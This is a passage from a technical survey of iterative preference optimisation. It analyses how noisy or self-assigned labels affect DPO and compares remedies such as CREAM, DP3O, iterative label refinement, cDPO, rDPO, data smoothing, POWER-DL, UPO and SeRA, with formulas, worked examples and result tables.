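With 45 per cent of labels reversed, an answer that should win 95 per cent of comparisons wins only 54.5 per cent, so almost every pair looks like a near-tie. The iterative run degenerated, and its win rate against the SFT model it started from was 24 per cent after one round and 17 per cent after three. Purely random labels would probably have left the win rate closer to 50 per cent, so the judge seems to have made consistent mistakes, which were then treated as certain in training because the labels were hard. This level of noise is extreme, however, and with 30 per cent of labels reversed, iterative DPO still improved every round and finished ahead of offline DPO.

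### When a model labels its own pairs

A self-rewarding loop has no outside judge to correct its mistakes. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version in which the policy ranks answers by implicit reward. In each round, the labelling step holds the model fixed and chooses the hard labels that minimise the DPO loss. The learning step then holds those labels fixed and updates the model to lower the loss further.

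The labelling step has a simple solution, which is to mark A as chosen whenever:

$$\log\frac{\pi_t(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)} \;\ge\; \log\frac{\pi_t(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}$$

Here π_t is the current policy and the reference is an earlier model. The label that minimises the loss is the ranking the model already has.

Suppose an earlier update happened to leave a 2-nat margin in favour of A. At β = 0.1, the loss is 0.60 if A is labelled the winner and 0.80 if B is, so the procedure chooses A. Training might then widen the margin to 10 nats, which lowers the loss for A to 0.31 and makes A an even clearer choice next time. The calculation would be the same if B were the better answer.

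Wang and colleagues prove that this procedure converges. Relabelling cannot raise the loss because it picks the labels with the lowest loss, and learning cannot raise it because it picks the best parameters for those labels. The loss never falls below zero, so a sequence that only goes down must approach some limit:

$$L(\theta_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) \;\le\; L(\theta_t, z_{t+1}) \;\le\; L(\theta_t, z_t)$$

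In this expression, θ stands for the model's parameters and z for the labels. The expression doesn't include answer quality, so a model that ranks every pair correctly and one that ranks every pair backwards can both follow the procedure to a loss near zero. The result concerns agreement between the model and its labels, and Wang and colleagues warn that errors in the self-assigned rewards can build up.

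The proof also doesn't closely match a real training run. Its inequalities compare losses on the same pairs, whereas the training loop draws new answers from each new model. The proof assumes that every learning step has an exact minimum, but with hard labels there may not be one unless another term in the loss limits the margin.

When a model trains on pairs it has labelled itself, training strengthens its rankings of those pairs, but not necessarily its rankings of new answers. In Wang and colleagues' ordinary self-rewarding runs with Llama 3, successive models agreed on fewer than half of the pairwise rankings. For small models that label their own pairs, inconsistent labels may therefore be as much of a problem as self-reinforcing ones.

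Graded labels do not remove the circularity. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a loop in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current policy, and training uses the size of the difference between two rewards instead of a binary label. If one puts this reward into the standard KL-penalised objective, with the current policy as reference, the best next policy is:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

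With β = 1, each round squares the odds. Two answers with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent move to 69 and 31 per cent after one round, and to 84 and 16 per cent after two. This improves accuracy when the model's most likely answer is right, but reinforces the mistake when it is wrong.

### How well implicit rewards judge answers

A policy that labels its own pairs would do less damage if its implicit reward were accurate and well calibrated. A well-calibrated judge is right about 55 per cent of the time when it gives a probability of 55 per cent. There is reason to doubt that implicit rewards meet this standard. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* reports Azar and colleagues' concern that DPO loses an important source of regularisation by dropping the separately learned reward function.

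Zhang and colleagues directly compared a separate judge with DPO's implicit reward and found that the judge estimated preference probabilities better. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model and treated its scores as the truth, so they knew the correct probability for every pair. They then used those scores to relabel a set of dialogue comparisons, and trained two preference models on the result, both starting from the same small SFT model. The separate judge, or explicit model, had an added output layer that turned its internal representation of an answer into a single score. The implicit model was a DPO policy, whose scores came from its probabilities.

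The team compared the two models' probabilities on validation pairs. They also sampled between 2 and 16 answers per prompt and had each model pick the best and the worst. The explicit model was more accurate for every number of answers.

The accuracy result is stronger than the calibration result. In the comparison, Zhang and colleagues define the implicit model's probability without β, although they include it elsewhere. Omitting β does not change which answer ranks higher, but it does change the confidence. With their β of 0.05, a margin of 2 nats implies a preference of 52.5 per cent, compared with 88 per cent without β. If they used the formula as printed, some of the apparent miscalibration comes from the calculation. The training conditions may also have differed. Zhang and colleagues describe them as the same, but their appendix lists a learning rate ten times as high for the explicit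 model.

A further experiment suggests why implicit models might become overconfident. The researchers picked the winner of each training pair at random, so there was nothing to learn, and trained both kinds of model for three passes over the data with the same learning rate. The explicit model's training loss stayed near that of random guessing. The implicit model's training loss fell almost to zero because it had memorised the random labels, and its loss on correctly labelled validation pairs rose. Training on single noisy observations risks the same kind of memorisation.

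Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the output layer. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the explicit score uses about 2,000 output parameters, while the implicit score uses about 103 million and can adjust a separate probability for every token. The rest of the explicit model is very large, so it might also memorise the labels with longer training.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers a related explanation, which is that implicit models rely more on the exact words of an answer than explicit models do. Training that raises an implicit model's reward for one answer may leave its reward for a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. The researchers trained both kinds of model on the same comparisons, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Explicit models usually ranked answers more accurately, both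 on the original kind of data and on paraphrased or translated answers. Reliance on exact words could matter in an iterative loop because the policy's wording changes between rounds.

The same study rules out the need to learn to write good answers as the reason implicit models judge badly. The team trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model identified the correct route in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, compared with 98.0 per cent for the explicit model, yet it could not generate a single correct route. Implicit models also judged as well as explicit ones, or better, when Razin and colleagues moved from general requests to mathematics and code.

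Another difficulty is that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated when the reference model gives an answer very little probability, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out. A rise in an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in ten billion gives the same implicit reward as a rise from 0.5 to 50 per cent, since both are hundredfold, even though in the first case the policy would still almost never write the answer.

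An explicit judge can be badly calibrated too. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, a language model supplied the true preferences. The explicit judge agreed with it on 82 per cent of pairs, but its expected calibration error, the average gap between a judge's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.24. A small model that was only prompted to choose the better answer did much worse, with 52 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.46. Self-rewarding loops often use such prompting, though usually with larger models.

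### Passing the judge's doubt to the policy

Zhang and colleagues call their soft-label method Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O). If the explicit judge gives the recorded winner a probability of p̂, the label becomes:

$$\tilde p = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

The setting α controls how much of the hard label remains. At α = 1, the method is ordinary DPO. At α = 0, the best margin for a near-tie with p̂ = 0.55 is 2 nats when β = 0.1, as in the earlier example. At α = 0.5, the label is 0.775 and the best margin is about 12 nats. If the policy's margin exceeds the best margin, the gradient reverses and narrows it.

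In the controlled experiment with accurate labels, DP3O had an average win rate of 68.0 per cent, about halfway between offline DPO and three rounds of iterative DPO. The quality of the probabilities mattered, as two methods that softened every label by the same amount did worse than ordinary DPO, and DP3O itself did worse when an implicit model supplied the probabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, soft labels reduce the random variation in the training signal but also pass on the judge's errors.

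The researchers also compared three ways of labelling pairs within the iterative loop. After three rounds, the win rate was 66.8 per cent when the policy's implicit reward chose the winners, 72.7 per cent with hard labels from the explicit judge, and 74.3 per cent with that judge's soft labels. The choice of judge therefore mattered more than the choice between hard and soft labels. Self-labelling produced the weakest of the three policies, but it still beat offline DPO, so three rounds of it were not harmful here.

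### When the judge and the examples are both unreliable

Soft labels help if the judge's confidence matches its accuracy. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies a harder case, in which the judge makes systematic mistakes and the policy has already been trained on flawed examples.

One study used small models to stand in for people who supervise tasks beyond their ability. A small model, fine-tuned on correct solutions, wrote example answers for new problems, and a larger model learned from these through SFT. The larger model became more accurate than its small teacher, but it also picked up some of the teacher's errors and fell well short of a model trained on correct solutions. A classifier built from the same small model then judged pairs of answers for several rounds of DPO.

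To vary label reliability, the researchers ran DPO with labels from this classifier, from an oracle that always picked the better answer by checking the true solution, and from an even mixture of the two, each at several values of β. With the oracle, smaller values of β consistently worked better. As the labels became less reliable, small values started to hurt, and with the classifier alone only a suitably large β produced any improvement.

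A large β prevents useful changes as well as harmful ones. With the oracle, the policies that moved furthest from the SFT model tended to improve most, because correcting the errors learned from bad examples took large changes, which strong regularisation prevented. β restrains the policy on every pair, whether the label is right or wrong. By the margin formula, raising β tenfold divides the best margin by ten for every soft-labelled pair. With hard labels, a larger β makes the pull fade at a smaller margin.

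The classifier's confidence helped to identify its more reliable judgements. In one setting, accuracy after a round of DPO was 32 per cent with all of the classifier's judgements and 36 per cent with only the most confident 15 per cent. Ye and colleagues therefore used the most confident judgements in their main experiments, but DPO still failed to keep improving.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses comparisons to improve the training answers and then trains a new model on them. Each round works as follows:

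1. Split the example answers into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write answers to the prompts in the half it did not see, since it might repeat memorised mistakes on its own half.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer if the new one wins, up to a limit of 15 per cent of the dataset, starting with the most confident judgements.
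5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the revised dataset.

A wrong judgement does limited harm in this procedure. When two answers are nearly tied, it only swaps one for another of similar quality, and no loss keeps pushing the two apart. Each new model also starts afresh, so it does not inherit damaged weights.

The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K when a 2-billion-parameter model supervises a 7-billion-parameter one. cDPO and rDPO are versions of DPO designed for labels that are wrong at random.

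| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| IPO | 36.0 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| cDPO | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| rDPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| ILR | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

DPO declined every round. IPO declined almost as much, even though its loss has a finite target, so unlimited margins cannot be the whole explanation. When a label is wrong, a smaller margin still trains the model to prefer the wrong response. cDPO held up better but did not improve on its first round. Ye and colleagues suggest that methods built for random errors struggle here because the judge's mistakes are systematic.

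ILR improved for three rounds before slipping slightly in the fourth. It also beat DPO on the team's other tests, which covered database queries, safe instruction following and GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. The two methods differ in several ways, including the loss, the source of the answers and the fresh start each round. Ye and colleagues tried DPO with two of ILR's components, the split between two models and the comparison with existing answers, but neither stopped the decline. The loss or the fresh start is therefore a more likely source of ILR's advantage. The judge was still necessary, because performance fell on every task when the researchers replaced answers without consulting it.

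A small study with people gave similar results. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain the machine-learning method random forest, described an unmapped forest in nature, and another worker later chose a model's correct explanation over this answer. Over two rounds, ILR improved the 70-billion-parameter model more than DPO did. With a small β, DPO improved quickly and then levelled off, while with a large β it improved slowly.

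DPO still improved the model when the oracle judge supplied good labels, even after SFT on the flawed examples. ILR was unnecessary when both the examples and the comparisons were reliable.

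## Softening, weighting and filtering preference labels

Soft labels require an estimate of how reliable each judgement is. A self-rewarding loop has no outside judge to supply one, and the policy's own implicit reward is often badly calibrated. CREAM, a method from Wang and colleagues, estimates reliability by comparing how the current model and its predecessor rank the same answers, and softens the labels when the rankings differ. Training noise should often flip the order of two nearly equal answers between rounds, but not when one is clearly better.

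### How CREAM works

The loop starts from a chat model, M0. Fine-tuning on about 3,400 human-annotated examples turns it into M1, and each preference round then produces the next model:

1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt.
2. The researchers rank the answers by the current model's implicit reward, with M0 as the reference model.
3. They rank the same five answers with the previous model, which gives a second ranking.
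4. They measure how well the two rankings agree and average the result over all prompts, which gives the consistency rate C.
5. The answers that the current model ranks first and last form the preference pair.
6. Training uses C as the label for every pair in the round.

The measure of agreement is Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad C = \frac{1+\bar\tau}{2}$$

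Here τ̄ is the average of τ over prompts, and C is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order. For example, five answers make ten pairs. If the models order seven pairs the same way and three differently, τ is 0.4 and C is 0.7.

The loss combines ordinary DPO with reversed DPO, in which the chosen and rejected answers swap places:

$$L = C\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^+,y^-) + (1-C)\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^-,y^+)$$

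This is the soft-label loss with C in place of p, which is known as label smoothing. The best margin is therefore logit(C)/β, or 8.5 nats when β = 0.1 and C = 0.7. At C = 1, the loss becomes ordinary DPO and has no finite optimum. At C = 0.5, the best policy keeps the reference model's odds, and below 0.5 it favours the answer that the current model ranked last.

By contrast, multiplying the ordinary DPO loss by C would only weaken the pull towards a wider margin, much as a lower learning rate does. The pull would never reach zero or reverse.

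### Five rounds with Llama 3

Wang and colleagues compared CREAM with a plain self-rewarding loop that uses hard labels. They measured average accuracy on five tests: the easy and challenging parts of ARC, OpenBookQA (elementary science), SIQA (social situations) and GSM8K. Some of the training prompts came from the same datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, the C that CREAM reports for each round and the margin that C implies.

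| Round | New model | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM | Average C | Best margin in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | M1 | 80.24 | 80.24 | – | – |
| 1 | M2 | 80.99 | 81.72 | 0.39 | −4.5 |
| 2 | M3 | 80.71 | 83.37 | 0.92 | 24.4 |
| 3 | M4 | 79.32 | 83.65 | 0.87 | 19.0 |
| 4 | M5 | 75.55 | 83.08 | 0.89 | 20.9 |
| 5 | M6 | 68.59 | 82.73 | 0.81 | 14.5 |

The plain loop lost 12.4 points between the first and fifth rounds, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 78 to 59 per cent. CREAM peaked in the third round and then lost less than a point, so it delayed the decline and made it much smaller, at least over five rounds.

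The choice of test questions alone could shift such an average by roughly half a point, so the differences in the first round mean little. The 14-point gap in the last round is far too large to explain this way. Each round used about 9,590 prompts and the researchers had collected only about 21,000, so repeated prompts may have contributed to the decline, but they would have affected both methods.

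### Alternatives to CREAM's loss

The researchers also tested other ways of restraining the training loop, mostly over two rounds. M1's average accuracy was 80.24% with Llama 3 and 49.35% with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Method | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.99 | 80.71 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Added "KL" penalty | 81.03 | 81.81 | 48.40 | 48.08 |
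| Best fixed value of C | 80.89 | 81.29 | 48.22 | 49.95 |
| DPO loss multiplied by 0.25 | 81.29 | 81.32 | – | – |
| Three judges, mean reward | 81.49 | 81.34 | – | – |
| Three judges, lowest reward | 80.66 | 80.98 | – | – |
| CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| External judge, hard labels | 83.09 | 82.12 | 58.86 | 59.35 |

With Llama 2, plain self-rewarding lost more than nine points in two rounds. CREAM prevented this loss but ended only about one point above M1, while the external judge, a separate reward model that also had access to the correct answers for the test tasks, added ten. Softening the labels kept the weaker model from getting worse but gave it little new information. The pattern was similar for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where M1 scored 55.4. After two rounds, plain self-rewarding scored 49.3 and CREAM scored 57.5.

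With Llama 3, CREAM overtook the external judge in the second round because the policy trained on the judge's labels got worse, especially on GSM8K, where its score fell from 80.8 to 76.0 per cent. Better labels therefore do not guarantee steady improvement if they are still hard labels.

The "KL" penalty in the table is unusual because its printed formula squares the difference between the two answers' probability ratios. It therefore restrains the gap within a pair and does not measure the policy's overall distance from the reference model. The three-judge methods trained three models with different learning rates and ranked the answers by the models' mean or lowest reward. This takes more computation than CREAM, which needs only the last two models.

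CREAM finished two points ahead of the best of five fixed values of C (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). The highest of these is almost the same as the 0.92 that CREAM reports for its second round, so the difference probably arose in the first round or by chance.

C controls how strongly training favours the winning answer, but the policy's own ranking still decides which answer wins. Wang and colleagues showed this limit in another experiment, where the policy still chose the winner but C was calculated with the external judge's ranking instead of the previous model's. With Llama 2, first-round accuracy rose from 48.8 to 50.2 per cent, still far below the 58.9 per cent reached when the external judge chose the winners. With Llama 3, the change made almost no difference.

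CREAM gives every pair in a round the same label, so it also does not single out near-ties, even though they motivate the method. When the researchers gave each prompt its own C, Llama 3 did worse, scoring 81.2 per cent in the first round and 82.2 per cent in the second. They attribute this to noisy estimates, which is plausible because each estimate uses only ten pairs of answers.

CREAM's success is somewhat surprising because softening every label equally did worse than ordinary DPO in Zhang and colleagues' controlled experiment. But that experiment used accurate labels and offline training, so uniform softening had less to correct.

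### Agreement between models is not accuracy

Two successive models can agree because both are right or because both have the same bias. The second model is derived from the first, so their errors are hardly independent.

A simple calculation shows how large the problem may be. If each model ranks a pair correctly with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability:

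$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

If two successive models each ranked pairs with 70 per cent accuracy and their errors were independent, they would agree on 58 per cent of pairs. Agreement of 92 per cent, as in CREAM's second round, would require an accuracy of about 96 per cent. But the paper reports ranking accuracy of no more than 70 per cent, both on a standard test of reward models and on the researchers' own preference data. Those tests use different pairs from the ones that determine C, but the gap is large enough to suggest that successive models share many of their errors.

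The labels are then still overconfident. If the policy picks the better answer 70 per cent of the time, a well-calibrated label would be 0.7, which gives a best margin of 8.5 nats. CREAM's label of 0.92 gives a best margin of 24.4 nats. The policy's accuracy on the training pairs may be higher than 70 per cent because these pairs contrast the best and worst of five answers.

A high consistency rate C can also result from a small update, because a model that barely changed during the last round will rank answers much as its predecessor did, whether or not the rankings are right. The direct evidence for CREAM is therefore that its rankings became somewhat more accurate than the plain loop's, rather than its consistency rate.

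### The first round's consistency of 0.39

The average C of 0.39 in the first round is a more basic problem. Because it is below one half, reversed DPO has the larger weight, and the loss is smallest when the policy favours the answers it ranked last. The pull in this wrong direction would be weak at first, about a fifth as strong as the pull from a hard label.

Wang and colleagues call 0.39 acceptable and say that it does not make training rely heavily on reversed preferences. They argue that C will rarely come close to zero because successive models behave similarly. However, the preferred order reverses whenever C is below one half.

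The paper's own theory does not call for a reversal. It adds a penalty of weight λ that pulls the policy's preference between two answers towards 50 per cent, and proves that this is equivalent to a soft label of:

$$C_\lambda = \frac{1+\lambda}{1+2\lambda}$$

This label falls from 1 towards one half as λ increases from zero, but never below one half. The algorithm replaces it with the approximation 1 − λ, where λ is the share of pairs on which the two models disagree. The approximation holds only for small λ. With 61 per cent disagreement, it gives 0.39, whereas the exact formula gives 0.73. The best margin under the approximation is therefore 4.5 nats in favour of the lower-ranked answer, when it should be 9.7 nats in favour of the higher-ranked one.

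If errors are independent, an agreement C below one half means that one of the two rankings is worse than chance, but does not identify which one. Reversing the current ranking would help if it is the one that is worse than chance.

The way the first round compares models may itself produce disagreement. The previous model is M0, whose log-ratio with itself is always zero, so the researchers rank its answers by plain log-probability. An answer with low probability under M0 therefore ranks low. But M0's probability is also the denominator in the current model's score, so the same low probability raises the answer in the other ranking. The low C may therefore be weak evidence about whether the labels are reliable.

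It is also unclear whether training used 0.39, because another table in the paper gives that figure as the plain loop's consistency between M1 and M2, and 0.73 as CREAM's. With 0.73, no labels would have been reversed. The good first-round result fits 0.73 better but does not prove that training used it. A simple safeguard would be to use the exact formula or set a minimum of 0.5 for C.

### Fixed corrections for noisy labels

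Conservative DPO (cDPO) uses the same loss as CREAM but fixes the softening in advance. The developer assumes that a share c of the labels is wrong and sets every pair's label to 1 − c. With c = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of 22 nats. cDPO needs no second model, but its softening stays the same even if the judge becomes less reliable over the rounds.

Robust DPO (rDPO) makes a different correction. It subtracts the reversed loss:

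$$L_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-c)\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^+,y^-) - c\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^-,y^+)}{1-2c}$$

If random errors flip a share c of the labels, the rDPO loss equals, on average, the ordinary DPO loss on correct labels. This holds only if the errors are random and the value of c used in the loss is about right. Even then, the loss for a single pair keeps falling without limit as the margin grows. These limits may help explain why rDPO declined about as much as ordinary DPO in Ye and colleagues' experiment with a systematically mistaken judge, while cDPO declined less.

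### Labels that change during training

A fixed correction treats all labels as equally doubtful. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) instead trains a separate reward model and uses it to revise its own labels during training. The paper starts with a simple example with three possible answers.

Of three answers, the first has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0, so the first should win 73 per cent of comparisons with either. The dataset compares the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third answer has a 27 per cent chance of winning that comparison. If it does, fitting the hard label exactly makes its learned reward infinitely higher than the first answer's, and a policy that maximises the learned reward chooses a bad answer.

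Iterative data smoothing alternates between two updates. The reward model trains on the labels for one pass through the data, and each label y then moves some way towards the model's own prediction:

$$y \leftarrow (1-s)\,y + s\,\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)$$

The experiments with language models used a step size s of 0.7. If a label starts at 1 and the model predicts 0.55, the first update lowers the label to 0.685. If the prediction stays the same, the next update lowers the label to 0.59.

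When the data contain many comparisons of the same two answers, the reward model learns their true win rate before the labels change much. When there are only a few, the labels drift towards the model's initial prediction of 50 per cent before the model has learned much from them, so these comparisons lose their influence.

The method depends on stopping at the right time. Zhu and colleagues prove that their equations have only one resting point, where all labels are 0.5 and all rewards are equal. Training for long enough would therefore erase real preferences as well as noise. In their experiments, they used a separate validation set to select the best checkpoint, which they restored after each pass.

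The experiments used reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences. With hard labels, test loss began to rise after one or two passes over the training data, but with smoothed labels it kept falling. A small policy trained with the hard-label reward model also got worse after a few thousand steps, while one trained with the smoothed-label reward model continued to improve.

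This work used one fixed set of comparisons, so it does not test repeated preference rounds. Zhu and colleagues focus on random variation in the labels and acknowledge that bias may also contribute to overfitting and overoptimisation. If a judge consistently favours longer answers, the many comparisons that reflect this bias would be the ones the model learns best.

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2025) apply the same idea to preference optimisation. They distinguish two kinds of harm from rare comparisons. The policy can learn to produce a poor answer that won by luck, or unlearn a good answer it already produced because that answer lost by luck. They construct small examples in which DPO, IPO and several related methods suffer both kinds of harm with probability at least 10 per cent, regardless of the amount of data. Keeping the policy close to the initial model does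 not prevent this.

Their method, POWER-DL, has a separate remedy for each kind. POWER, which protects against lucky poor answers, looks for a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. In practice, its loss is similar to DPO's, but it uses average log-probabilities per token, has no reference model and adds a term that raises the probability of chosen answers. Dynamic labels (the DL in the name) protect against unlucky good answers.

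A dynamic label starts at 1 and moves at each step towards the value that would make the gradient for its pair zero. If the dataset contains only one comparison of two answers, this value is the policy's current implied preference, and the update has the same form as iterative data smoothing. The theory shows that the policy stays close to its initial preference on rarely compared pairs and learns the observed win rate on frequently compared ones.

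The theory gives each possible answer its own parameter, and one can count how often the data compare any two answers. A language model's training data rarely compare the same two answers twice, so how quickly the model learns a preference depends on how many other pairs push the same weights in the same direction. The proof does not cover this effect.

The main experiments were nevertheless favourable. Rashidinejad and Tian trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on two collections of prompts, using either existing pairs or pairs that the initial chat model generated and an external reward model ranked. The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well models follow instructions.

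| Method | HelpSteer2, existing pairs | HelpSteer2, own answers | UltraFeedback, existing pairs | UltraFeedback, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
| cDPO | 19.1 | 42.3 | 21.1 | 45.0 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 43.5 | 23.7 | 46.9 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |

Dynamic labels added between 2.0 and 3.6 points to POWER and also helped in all four settings on Arena-Hard. Fixed softening was less reliable. On AlpacaEval, cDPO beat ordinary DPO by at most 1.4 points in three settings and lost by 1.5 points in the fourth. The much larger gains on existing HelpSteer2 pairs came mostly from POWER's loss, so they are not evidence for changing labels.

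### Measuring what the judge does not know

A judge may be uncertain because two answers are equally good or because it has learned too little to compare them. *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect the second kind of uncertainty. Its method, UPO, trains the policy, a reward model and an estimator in every round. The estimator takes a prompt with two answers and predicts whether the answer labelled as better really is better.

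In each round, the policy generates at least four answers per prompt and the reward model ranks them. Each pair combines an answer from the upper part of the ranking with one from the lower part. With six answers, this leaves nine of the 15 possible pairs.

The estimator then judges each pair ten times with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each pass. If the predictions vary widely, the estimator has probably not learned enough to judge the pair. UPO measures the variation as:

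$$B = H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p_t)}$$

H is the entropy of a prediction. The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the separate predictions. If half the passes give the winner a probability of 0.95 and half give 0.15, the average is 0.55 and B is 0.38, which indicates high uncertainty. If all ten passes give 0.55, the average is the same but B is zero.

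UPO therefore treats a near-tie as fully reliable if the estimator consistently scores it as one. Its measure can identify pairs that the estimator has not learned to judge, but it does not stop a known 55 per cent preference from being turned into a certain label. An estimator with a stable bias would also have a low B.

The method uses B twice. Pairs with a low B have a higher probability P of entering the training set, where these probabilities add up to one across all pairs. The loss then combines DPO with reversed DPO, as in CREAM, but with a separate weight for each pair:

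$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^+,y^-) + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^-,y^+), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{P+1}$$

The printed formula for α cannot work as intended. P is at most 1, so α is at least one half, and the reversed order always receives at least as much weight as the intended one. With thousands of pairs, P would be tiny and the labels almost completely reversed. The policies improved, so the experiments presumably scaled P differently. The loss also includes a term that raises the probability of the chosen answer, as in Pang and colleagues' method.

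Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds of UPO with the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. It won 69.9 per cent of comparisons with the initial SFT model after the first round, 71.5 per cent after the second and 70.2 per cent after the third. One round of ordinary DPO on the original preference data won 66.4 per cent. On GSM8K and MATH, a Qwen2 model also did best after the second round, but its scores changed by only a few tenths of a point.

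The gains came mostly from the additional data. When the researchers pooled the original pairs with the filtered pairs from all three rounds and trained once with ordinary DPO, the model won 70.4 per cent of comparisons with the SFT model, about the same as three rounds of UPO. Against GPT-4, it won 12.0 per cent, slightly less than UPO's 13.0. Neither comparison isolates the effect of selecting reliable pairs, which would require an iterative run with the same number of unselected pairs.

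### Removing pairs with small margins

A developer can drop a pair with a doubtful label instead of softening the label. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's implicit reward to choose which pairs to keep. For each pair in the original dataset, it calculates a margin that measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the recorded winner. A large positive margin means the policy has learned the recorded preference, while a negative one means the implicit reward is higher for the recorded loser.

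SeRA's first round is ordinary DPO on the whole dataset. In each later round, it keeps the 70 per cent of original pairs with the largest margins. The current policy writes several new answers to each prompt, and SeRA pairs the best with the worst according to the policy's implicit reward. The new pairs with the largest margins fill the remaining 30 per cent of the training set. In the third round, the margins combine the changes from the last two updates, with a weight of 0.3 on the older one, to reduce the influence of any single model's bias.

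Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns before they memorise exceptions, which partly justifies this selection. After one round, the policy may have learned what most of the labels have in common without yet fitting the wrong ones. However, the filter may also remove correct labels that are hard for the policy to fit, and these may be the most useful for training.

SeRA usually beat ordinary iterative DPO when a different language model judged the answers. The table gives percentage win rates against the SFT model on UltraFeedback's test prompts.

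| Model | DPO | Iterative DPO | SeRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 59.8 | 64.4 | 73.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 57.5 | 65.9 | 71.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.6 | 81.8 | 84.4 |

SeRA's advantage was smallest for the largest model. On the Alpaca test prompts, Mistral scored slightly lower with SeRA (86.9 per cent) than with iterative DPO (89.0 per cent). A version with many more self-generated pairs reached 92.7 per cent, but it also had a larger training set.

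In a separate test with TinyLlama, filtering helped by itself. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, iterative DPO scored 63.0 per cent, filtering without new answers 65.4 and the full method 66.1. On summaries of Reddit posts, the corresponding scores were 59.6, 61.0 and 62.7.

Ko and colleagues also reversed 20 or 40 per cent of the labels at random. SeRA beat cDPO, rDPO and IPO on most measures, and its lead over ordinary and iterative DPO was much larger than with clean labels. One would expect this if the policy learns the majority pattern and the filter removes labels that contradict it. The result is weaker evidence of how SeRA would perform with a judge whose mistakes are systematic.

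Different models kept similar pairs. The overlap between their selections (shared pairs divided by all pairs that either model selected) was at least 0.83, whereas two random selections of 70 per cent of the pairs would have an overlap of about 0.54. The margins therefore seem to reflect something about the data as well as each model's peculiarities, although the models could share a bias.

The original labels probably protect somewhat against self-reinforcing errors. Training only on the policy's own pairs worked less well than mixing them with the original dataset, and performance dropped slightly when the policy's pairs outnumbered the original ones three to one. Ko and colleagues suggest that the policy's bias or a lack of variety in its answers may explain this drop.

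### How many rounds each method was tested for

Most of these methods have had only short tests in an iterative loop.

| Method | Longest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CREAM | Five rounds of new answers | Peaked in round 3, then fell 0.9 points |
| UPO | Three rounds of new answers | Peaked in round 2, then fell 1.3 points |
| SeRA | Three rounds, the first on existing pairs only | Usually beat iterative DPO |
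| POWER-DL | One round in the main tests, three in a further test | Kept its advantage over iterative DPO |
| Iterative data smoothing | Repeated passes over one fixed dataset | Prevented the reward model from overfitting |

A test of two or three rounds can miss most of the damage. In Wang and colleagues' plain self-rewarding run with Llama 3, accuracy was 0.3 points below its peak after two rounds and 1.7 points below after three, but it had fallen by more than 12 points by the fifth.

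## What the loss does to chosen and rejected answers

Soft labels and filters limit how far DPO separates the two answers in a pair, but they do not determine whether the chosen answer becomes more likely. Because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can fall while both lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody rated.

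Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

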